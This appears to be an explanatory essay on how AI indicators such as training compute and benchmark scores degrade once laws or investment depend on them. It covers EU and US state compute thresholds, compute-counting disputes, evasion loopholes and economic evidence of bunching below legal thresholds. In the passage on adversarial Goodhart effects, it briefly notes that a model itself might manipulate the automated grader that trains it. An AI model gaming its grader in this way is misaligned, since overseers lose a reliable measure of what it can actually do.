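# What happens to AI indicators when regulation or investment depends on them

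## How does an AI indicator become a target, and what goes wrong when it does?

An AI indicator is a measurement that people use as evidence about something harder to observe, such as how capable or dangerous a model is. Governments, investors and AI developers have begun to attach consequences to these measurements. A rule or agreement that ties an action to an indicator is a trigger, and the value at which the action starts is the threshold. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, the indicator is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the threshold is 10^25, and the action is to impose extra safety duties on the company that built the model. The company knows the rule and has some control over the number of operations.

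### The quantities in use

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs so that they become more likely. Both stages consist of arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second need about twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10^26.

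Unlike compute, which measures what went into a model, a benchmark measures the model's output on a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Investors also watch revenue and user numbers, and legislators have recently started using revenue too.

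The amount of arithmetic used to train a model is a useful measure because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. But a regulator can't tell from it how much a model would help someone make biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to keep the ability to replace the metric itself as well as adjust its value.

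### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation increasingly based policy on the quantity of money. Money can be measured more or less broadly, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account by Goodhart, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

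Goodhart meant his 1975 remark as a throwaway joke, based on a limited set of observations. (The economist Robert Lucas gave a related argument a deeper theoretical basis.) *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2020) dates Britain's main period of targeting from 1976, so the remark came before most of the British experience. The evidence available in 1975 was also hard to interpret, because an oil shock, a property boom and bust and a jump in inflation had disturbed every relationship at once. A central bank that picks the measure of money with the best past fit is also partly selecting for luck, so the fit of the chosen measure would probably have worsened more than that of the others even if nobody had tried to control it.

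Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, does describe a plausible mechanism, though. He recalls the Bank's debates around 1970 about controlling credit through a required ratio of liquid assets, meaning assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash. Commercial bills, a kind of short-term company debt, counted as liquid, but ordinary loans did not. A bank short of liquid assets could make bills cheaper for its customers than loans, and they would switch. The ratio would then rise even though the same firms owed the banks about as much as before. Goodhart also noticed that authorities who have announced a target want to report success, so they may be tempted not to intervene when they see someone manipulating the result.

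Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached a similar view of social statistics at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will damage the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors earned money according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on that test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, they replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to improve scores on that test. Campbell thought a test that was a good indicator under ordinary teaching could become a bad one once the scores were the goal. A developer who trains a model on benchmark questions is doing the same thing as the Texarkana contractors.

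The most quoted wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less an employer learns about a student from it, even if nobody cheats. Strathern's wording is neater than Goodhart's, but it presents as certain what he described as a tendency. How far and how fast a given indicator degrades has to be established from evidence.

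### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so the regulator accepts every case in which a metric M reaches some threshold c.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise:

M = G + noise

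A high score on an indicator reflects both real quality and luck. If quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than the average model. A company that trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score will run into this problem even if its staff are honest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, treats this as the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to correct for, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score to match.

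That remedy depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation with different kinds of error. Errors that follow a bell curve do only mild harm. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in true quality, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The model is very simple, but it shows that the damage depends on rare, extreme errors, and a regulator will have seen few of these when choosing the metric.

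The extremal variant arises when selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, if a benchmark's answer key contains a few errors, a higher score means a better model between 30% and 80%, but near the very top a model can gain only by reproducing the errors. According to *Embedded Agency*, this failure is harder to foresee than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

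Causal failure happens when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied models trained against an automated grader, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

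The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of incentives, once the regulator rewards a metric, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus that metric. They cite the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. An AI developer who knows which test a regulator will use can train on close copies of its questions. If crossing a threshold brings a burden, the metric is subtracted instead, and the developer wants a low score. The adversary can also be the model itself. The 2022 experimenters thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their results might not apply to stronger ones.

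Of the four variants, only the adversarial one requires anyone to have a motive for misleading the regulator, so an indicator's failure doesn't prove that someone gamed it. Regulators also can't count on stopping in time. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point of breakdown in advance. They build on this to make a much larger claim about losing control of AI, which needs further premises, but the narrower point is already a problem for anyone who has to write a threshold into law.

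### What happens when only the score pays

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. If the employer pays for the measured task, workers put more effort into it and less into the others. The same can happen to an AI developer, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A developer has 100 units of effort. Each unit spent on general capability adds 1 point to both true capability and the benchmark score. Each unit spent tuning the model to the benchmark adds 3 points to the score and nothing to true capability.

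| Effort on capability | Effort on tuning | True capability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 140 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

The score in the top row is a perfect indicator of capability. Moving one unit to tuning lowers true capability by one point and raises the score by two, so a developer who earns money only from the score moves all 100 units. This triples the score and reduces capability to zero. A rival that puts all 40 of its units into tuning scores 120 and overtakes an honest competitor with 100 units.

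Real developers also have customers, who notice whether a model works. Suppose investors pay p for each score point and customers pay v for each point of true capability. A unit of capability work now earns p + v, and a unit of tuning earns 3p. Capability work earns more as long as v is more than twice p, so in this example a modest reward for the score does no harm, but a large one shifts the whole budget to tuning. Holmström and Milgrom similarly concluded that when an important part of a job can't be measured, employers may do best to attach only weak incentives to the part that can.

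The all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that returns to tuning never diminish. Suppose instead that the first 20 units of tuning bring 3 points each and later ones bring half a point each. A developer who is paid only for the score now stops tuning at 20 units, which gives the second row of the table, a score of 140 and a capability of 80. If every developer with more than 20 units does the same, all their scores overstate capability by 60 points and the ranking stays correct. A buyer choosing between these models loses little, but a law that takes effect at a score of 120 applies to models it was not meant to cover.

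### Relabelling, substitution and drift

Suppose a new model performs very well and its developer reports training compute just under a legal threshold. There are three quite different explanations.

One possibility is relabelling, where the developer changed how it counts or describes the work without changing the work. For instance, it might have declared the last stage of training a separate project. The borrowers who moved from loans to bills did something close to this. Another is substitution, where the developer changed the activity itself to move the number. It might have cut the training run short and used the spare chips to let the finished model work longer on each question. The last is drift, where the indicator loses its meaning though nobody was responding to the law. Better methods may allow any developer to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so that 10^26 operations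 no longer marks the level legislators had in mind.

Relabelling is in principle the easiest to detect, because it leaves physical traces such as chip-hours and electricity use unchanged. If reported compute falls while these stay the same, the accounting has changed. Substitution shows up in those records as a real shift from one use of the chips to another.

Substitution and drift are harder to tell apart, since both involve real changes in how developers build models. Comparing developers the rule covers with those it does not can help, because technical progress reaches both groups, while a response to the rule should appear mainly in the first. Goodhart made a rough comparison of this sort in 1975, between the money measures that governments had targeted and those they had not. Good comparison groups are scarce for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency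 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, points out that the American state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer.

Timing can also help distinguish drift from a response to a rule. Drift should be visible before anyone proposes the rule, but people also react to rules they see coming. Goodhart describes British companies drawing on their agreed overdrafts early when they expected tighter credit controls. New York's governor signed that state's AI law in December 2025, more than a year before it takes effect, so a search for responses should cover the period from the bill's introduction onward, if not earlier. An excess of models just below the threshold would also point to a response, since technical progress alone gives no reason for models to cluster below a round legal number. Internal documents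 may settle a particular case, but they will often show mixed motives, because a cheaper training method saves money whether or not it also avoids a legal duty.

### The triggers now in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Alston & Bird report that California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same threshold for New York's RAISE Act. Illinois also uses it in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The definition in the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers later fine-tuning and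 reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so developers can't stay under the threshold simply by relabelling some of the training as fine-tuning.

California, New York and Illinois all place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's original RAISE Act identified large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 operations so far and cite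 projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue tier | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
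| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | Safety framework and incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | As in California, plus yearly audits of large developers | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |

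## What counts as a model's training compute under the law?

A developer has to decide which work counts towards a model's training, then estimate how many operations that work took. The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages, gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in more detail what the regulator counts. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to impose fines began in August 2026.

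California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). New York's amended RAISE Act has the same wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

### Two ways to estimate the number

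One method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass). Training needs about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

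where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model sees, repeats included. One of the Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula works for models that use every parameter on every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. A developer who enters the total can overstate the compute many times over. The formula also omits the operations that relate tokens to one another, which become significant when a model trains on very long texts.

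The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches in practice. If 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second run for 35 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 6×10^24 operations. A developer who didn't measure utilisation and assumed 50%, as the Commission did in its examples, would arrive at 7.6×10^24.

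Hardware records also include recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six to eight operations per parameter per token. The Commission excludes these extra operations. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, also excludes them, because they only save memory and don't make the model more capable. Developers who work from hardware records therefore have to subtract them.

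The European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could report 8×10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.04×10^25, which is over the threshold.

### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6×10^24 FLOP for pretraining. The developer also used 3×10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) and 2×10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

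| What the developer counts | Total | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6×10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8×10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 9×10^24 | No |
| All of them | 1.1×10^25 | Yes |

Under the Commission's guidelines, all of them count, so the law presumes that this model poses systemic risk. The developer must estimate the total before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25. If it had not yet planned the reinforcement learning, its first estimate would be 9×10^24 and the duty to notify would arise later. The guidelines therefore also require it to keep monitoring the total.

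These additions used to matter less. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

A version of the model ten times larger would raise the same problem in California. SB 53 plainly covers the pretraining and reinforcement learning, which total 8×10^25 operations. It doesn't mention the 3×10^25 operations used for synthetic data, and the model passes the 10^26 threshold only if those count.

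### The disputed items

| Item | European Commission | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Discarded runs | Do not count if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Merged or reused models | Their earlier training counts | Earlier training of a modified model counts; merging not mentioned |
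| Safety testing | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety training | Counts | Counts as fine-tuning |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded, and this can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so 3×10^24 operations produce about 15 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of those tokens and only they counted, the compute for synthetic data would shrink to 3×10^23 operations and the total would fall to 8.3×10^24, which is below the threshold.

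The exception for public data has a practical reason, since a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. But the guidelines don't limit the exception to data that other people published. Read literally, it would let the developer in the example bring its total down to 8×10^24 by putting its synthetic data online, without changing the model.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute the teacher used to generate any private training text for the student. A student could therefore gain much of the ability of a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP and still have a counted total of 3×10^24 FLOP.

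Another passage of the guidelines leads to the opposite result when a company distils its own model. It treats whatever a developer builds from its own large pretraining run as part of the same model, and the Commission names distillation as one of the techniques covered. On that reading, the company has the same duties for the student as for the teacher, but a competitor that trained an identical student on the teacher's outputs would not have them.

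The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment removed that provision.

Fine-tuning by the original developer counts toward a model's training compute in Europe, California and New York. Under the European Commission's rule, a different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects the rule to exclude most fine-tuning.

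Under this rule, a model can exceed the threshold without any company automatically having the extra duties. Suppose company A trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and company B adds 2.5×10^24, or 31% of A's amount. The final model has used 1.05×10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. But A's original model is under it, and B added less than a third of A's compute, so neither company automatically has the extra duties. A would have them if it had done the additional training itself or hired B to do it. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

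California's SB 53 has no one-third rule. It counts the original training run toward a modified model's compute, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether A's computing operations would count as B's.

Developers can average the parameters of several trained models, or enlarge a trained model and continue training. In both cases, the Commission counts the compute used to train the original models toward the new model's total. Merging three models trained with 4×10^24 floating-point operations each would give a total of 1.2×10^25, although the merging takes almost no arithmetic.

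Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, don't count toward its training compute in Europe. If they did, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to test less. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does count, because it changes the model's parameters. Exempting this training would remove a possible reason to do less of it, but developers could then describe ordinary fine-tuning as safety training.

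Running a finished model is called inference. Generating synthetic data with a model is inference, and in Europe those operations count towards the training compute of the model that trains on the data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it surveys attaches any duty to inference, which is true when the inference is for users.

### The case for a narrow count and the case for a broad one

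The Frontier Model Forum would count less compute than the Commission in some respects. It leaves out all discarded versions and branches of a model because, it reasons, the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It also treats models that were never trained together as separate, even when they work as one product, such as a chatbot and its safety filter. When several variants of one model exceed a threshold, it would ask the developer to report only the best one every six months, because assessing each variant is expensive and adds little.

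Developers could exploit each of these exclusions. A company could build one product from five separately trained specialist models, each just under the threshold. It could also choose the criteria for its "best" variant, and a variant that is weaker overall might be more capable at a dangerous task. The Forum lets developers choose between the formula and the hardware method depending on context, so a company could try both and report the lower result.

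Discarded runs are the hardest of these cases to settle. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the stock market filings of two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Before the final run, developers run experiments at various scales and train models that they never release. This work makes the final run more efficient, which is a reason to count it. However, one experiment may improve ten later models, and any division of its compute among them would be arbitrary. The Commission compromises by excluding a discarded run if people only learned from it and counting it if its data or parameters went into the final model.

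*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameter updates unless it meets stated criteria for exclusion. This makes it harder for a developer to omit a new technique because nobody had listed it. But if research experiments also counted, many models now well below the 10^25 threshold would pass it without being any more capable, and legislators would have to raise the threshold to cover the same models as before.

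### What the $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 paid for

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the press widely reported that it had cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The report states that this covers only the official training of the model, not earlier research or the smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also excludes staff salaries.

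DeepSeek's figure was reasonable for what it described, but people mistakenly compared it with other companies' entire development budgets. A law that relied on cost without defining it could lead to the same mistake. The original RAISE Act required a model to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the amendment removed the cost test, as Cooley notes. If such a test covers only the final run, a company can spend far more than the limit on experiments and remain exempt.

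Estimates of training compute can differ widely depending on which parameters are counted. According to the same technical report, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP if only the active parameters are counted, and 6×10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold, if all of them are.

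Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. At the chip's peak speed for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 4.7×10^24. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high. Using that speed doubles the estimate to 9.5×10^24, just below the threshold. The formula with active parameters is the most reliable of these methods because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Outsiders can rarely make this check. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods.

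### Loopholes as problems of legal drafting

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could keep a capable model under a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission's guidelines appeared, and the American rule they discussed, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force. Their proposals remain useful because they quantify the choices a legislator faces.

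The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could train a model with just under 10^26 operations and then improve it with a second, smaller round of training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, appeared when fine-tuning reached 14.4%. Under that rule, a developer could add 14% to a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, reach 1.03×10^26 and still report 9×10^25. SB 53 avoids this by counting fine-tuning from the first operation.

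For distillation and other ways of reusing a model, they recommended that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold. A student model trained with 2×10^24 operations could then count as if it had used 2×10^25. But tenfold is the upper end of the estimate, and applying it to every student model would bring many weak models under the law. A workable law would need to specify who determines the saving in each case.

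They estimate that expanding an existing model takes 20% to 76% less compute than training an equally good model from scratch. The Commission now includes the earlier training in the total but doesn't adjust for this saving. If an expanded model used 8×10^24 operations in total, training an equally good one from scratch would have taken between 1×10^25 and 3.3×10^25. The expanded model therefore stays below the 10^25 threshold, though it would reach or pass it if the Commission adjusted for the saving.

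The last loophole they describe is to use less compute for training and more for answering each question. They estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can usually replace about 99% of the training compute, and they wanted regulators to take this into account. A rule that applies before release can't easily do so, because customers later choose how long the model works on their questions. Legislators could require developers to assume the highest setting they offer, but developers could raise that setting after the assessment.

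Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. An auditor can check the operations a developer performed against chip records, but a multiplier for operations it avoided depends on research estimates that may soon be out of date. California will have to consider this difference when it reviews its definition of a frontier model. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter, taking into account whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered.

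## Do firms gather just below legal thresholds, and do AI developers?

A developer that expects to slightly exceed a compute threshold can count the compute differently or use less of it. If many developers did either, models would cluster just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. Economists have measured bunching among taxpayers, employers and banks, where one threshold can affect thousands of people or firms. Their studies also show how hard it can be to tell false reporting from a real change in behaviour.

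### Kinks and notches

A kink is a threshold where the charge on each additional unit rises. Most income tax brackets are kinks, because someone who earns slightly more than the limit pays the higher rate only on the excess. A notch is a threshold where the total burden jumps. The compute thresholds in AI law are notches, because a developer whose model is 1% over the line has the same duties as one whose model is 50% over.

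Suppose that without any law a developer would train a model with d percent more compute than the threshold. It picked that size as the most profitable one, so giving up the last percent costs very little, and deeper cuts cost progressively more. With invented numbers, let the profit lost by stopping at the threshold be $50,000 × d², and let compliance cost $5 million. The developer stops at the threshold if

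50,000 × d² < 5,000,000

which is true whenever d is below 10.

| Planned compute above the threshold | Profit lost by stopping at it | Cost of complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 million | $5 million | Stop |
| 5% | $1.25 million | $5 million | Stop |
| 10% | $5 million | $5 million | Indifferent |
| 20% | $20 million | $5 million | Cross |

If all developers behaved like this, there would be a spike of models at the threshold and none in the 10% above it. Doubling the compliance cost would widen the gap only to about 14%. A kink, such as a charge of $100,000 for every percent above the threshold, would have a much smaller effect. Each developer would trim its model by one percentage point, and only those that had planned to exceed the threshold by 1% or less would end up at it.

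### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, researchers need to know how many firms would have been near the threshold without it. They sort the firms into narrow size bands, set aside the bands around the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the bands they set aside gives a predicted number for each one. The excess is then

B = sum of (observed − predicted), over the bands just below the threshold

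and the same subtraction just above the threshold gives the number of firms missing there.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, improved on this method by estimating how many people don't react to a notch. Someone slightly above a tax notch pays more in extra tax than they earned in extra income, so they would be better off earning less. Anyone who stays in this range is presumably unaware of the notch or unable to adjust. If the curve predicts 100 taxpayers in part of this range and 60 remain, then about 60% of people don't react, and the whole excess below the notch comes from the other 40%. An observed excess of 80 people would therefore become 200 (80 ÷ 0.4) if everyone reacted.

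The method assumes the curve would have been smooth without the rule. It also assumes that the researchers set aside a wide enough range to include everyone who moved, and that few people left the data, for example by giving up work. The correction for people who don't react assumes they are equally common throughout the range from which people move.

The threshold also mustn't be a number that people favour for another reason, such as its roundness. Almost 60% of the self-employed Pakistanis in Kleven and Waseem's data reported incomes in exact thousands of rupees, and the tax thresholds were round numbers too. Kleven and Waseem therefore analysed the rest separately, and for the full group they compared the thresholds with similar round numbers that didn't affect tax. A study of AI models would need a similar check, since 10^25 and 10^26 are round numbers and published compute figures are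 often rough.

### Pakistani taxpayers

Pakistan's income tax was unusual in applying each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for the self-employed rose by 2.5 percentage points, so one more rupee of income cost about 7,500 rupees in tax. Kleven and Waseem analysed all personal income tax returns from 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Self-employed people bunched below every tax threshold that Kleven and Waseem examined, and the bunching was stronger where the rate rose more.

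Even so, in the income range where earning less would have left people with more money after tax, 50–80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners did not respond. Kleven and Waseem estimated that bunching would have been two to five times larger for the self-employed, and ten times larger for wage earners, if nothing had stopped people from adjusting. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), also reports that most taxpayers in this range did not respond.

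Large bunching doesn't mean that people are very sensitive to tax in general. The usual measure of sensitivity is an elasticity, here the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each additional rupee. Kleven and Waseem give a simple approximation, which they regard as an upper bound:

elasticity ≈ (fractional change in income)² ÷ (jump in tax rate ÷ share of income kept before the jump)

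If someone who keeps 95% of their income faces a jump of 2.5 percentage points in their tax rate and cuts their income by 5%, the elasticity is 0.05² ÷ (0.025 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.1, which is small. Most of the lower estimates for the self-employed were between 0.05 and 0.20, although the notches changed their incomes by 5–15%. A cluster of AI models below a threshold therefore doesn't show that regulation in general strongly discourages AI development, because developers may lose little by stopping slightly short.

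A 2008 reform provided a good test of whether the notches had caused the bunching. It let wage earners choose a tax schedule with kinks, which in effect removed the notches for anyone who chose the cheaper option. Bunching disappeared at the old thresholds, except for a small amount at 500,000 rupees, where people still had a reason to stay below the threshold because they could avoid filing a return.

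Kleven and Waseem could partly separate relabelling from substitution among wage earners, because employers reported wages to the tax authority independently. These wages showed about two-thirds as much bunching as taxable income did, and would have shown none if people had only lied about their other income or deductions. Although employers could have colluded with their staff, this suggests that most of the response was a real change in work. The self-employed had no employer to report their income and audits were rare, so their bunching could have come from either real changes in work or false reporting.

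### French firms with 49 employees

France has a well-known legal threshold at 50 employees. Firms that reach it must, among other things, set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) studies the threshold's effect using tax records from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

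In most countries, the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Garicano and colleagues used this line to predict what France would look like without the rule. France had more firms than predicted with about 46 to 49 employees, and fewer with 50 to about 58. Above that size, the number of firms followed a lower, parallel line. The researchers concluded that the rules cost large firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Allowing for France's limited wage flexibility, they put the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP.

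They thought it unlikely that firms lying about their size explained much. Workers are hard to hide, France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and firms just below the threshold invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours. Firms could also stay below the threshold by splitting in two, but stand-alone firms showed the same break at 50 workers as firms in larger groups.

The headcounts in the tax records, however, came from the employers themselves. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated them from the payroll records that firms submit for social security, using the same definition of size. The spike at 49 disappeared.

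They then compared the two numbers for each firm. The share of firms that reported too few employees rose from about 50% just below the threshold to 70% just above it. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49. Confusion over definitions would not produce errors that match each firm's distance from 49.

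Under-reporting headcount on the tax return was useful to firms even though labour law used a different measure, full-time equivalents over a period of months. Outsiders couldn't calculate that measure, so a union looking for firms without a works council could see only the declared headcount, and a firm faced little risk of a penalty for misstating it. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, also compared firms on either side of the threshold, followed those that under-reported, and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on growth.

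The spike at 49 therefore looks like relabelling, and is poor evidence that firms refused to hire a fiftieth worker. This doesn't fully settle the dispute over cost. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, which showed a weaker jump, and got similar estimates. Their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower number of firms at all sizes above the threshold, and less on the spike. But they also assume that those firms obeyed the rules, and many evidently did not.

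### American banks

After the financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties on those with more than $50 billion. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) explains that banks above $50 billion had to write yearly plans for their own orderly closure and undergo tests of whether they could survive a severe recession.

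Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, examined banks' behaviour as well as their size relative to the thresholds. Banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest on commercial loans. This is substitution, because a bank that only described its assets differently would have no reason to charge its customers more. The result doesn't rule out relabelling, since a bank could also move some assets off its books before a reporting date.

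The placement and timing of the bunching support the same explanation. In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao found an excess of banks at the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds after the Act. They found none at those sizes before the Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round numbers but have no legal significance.

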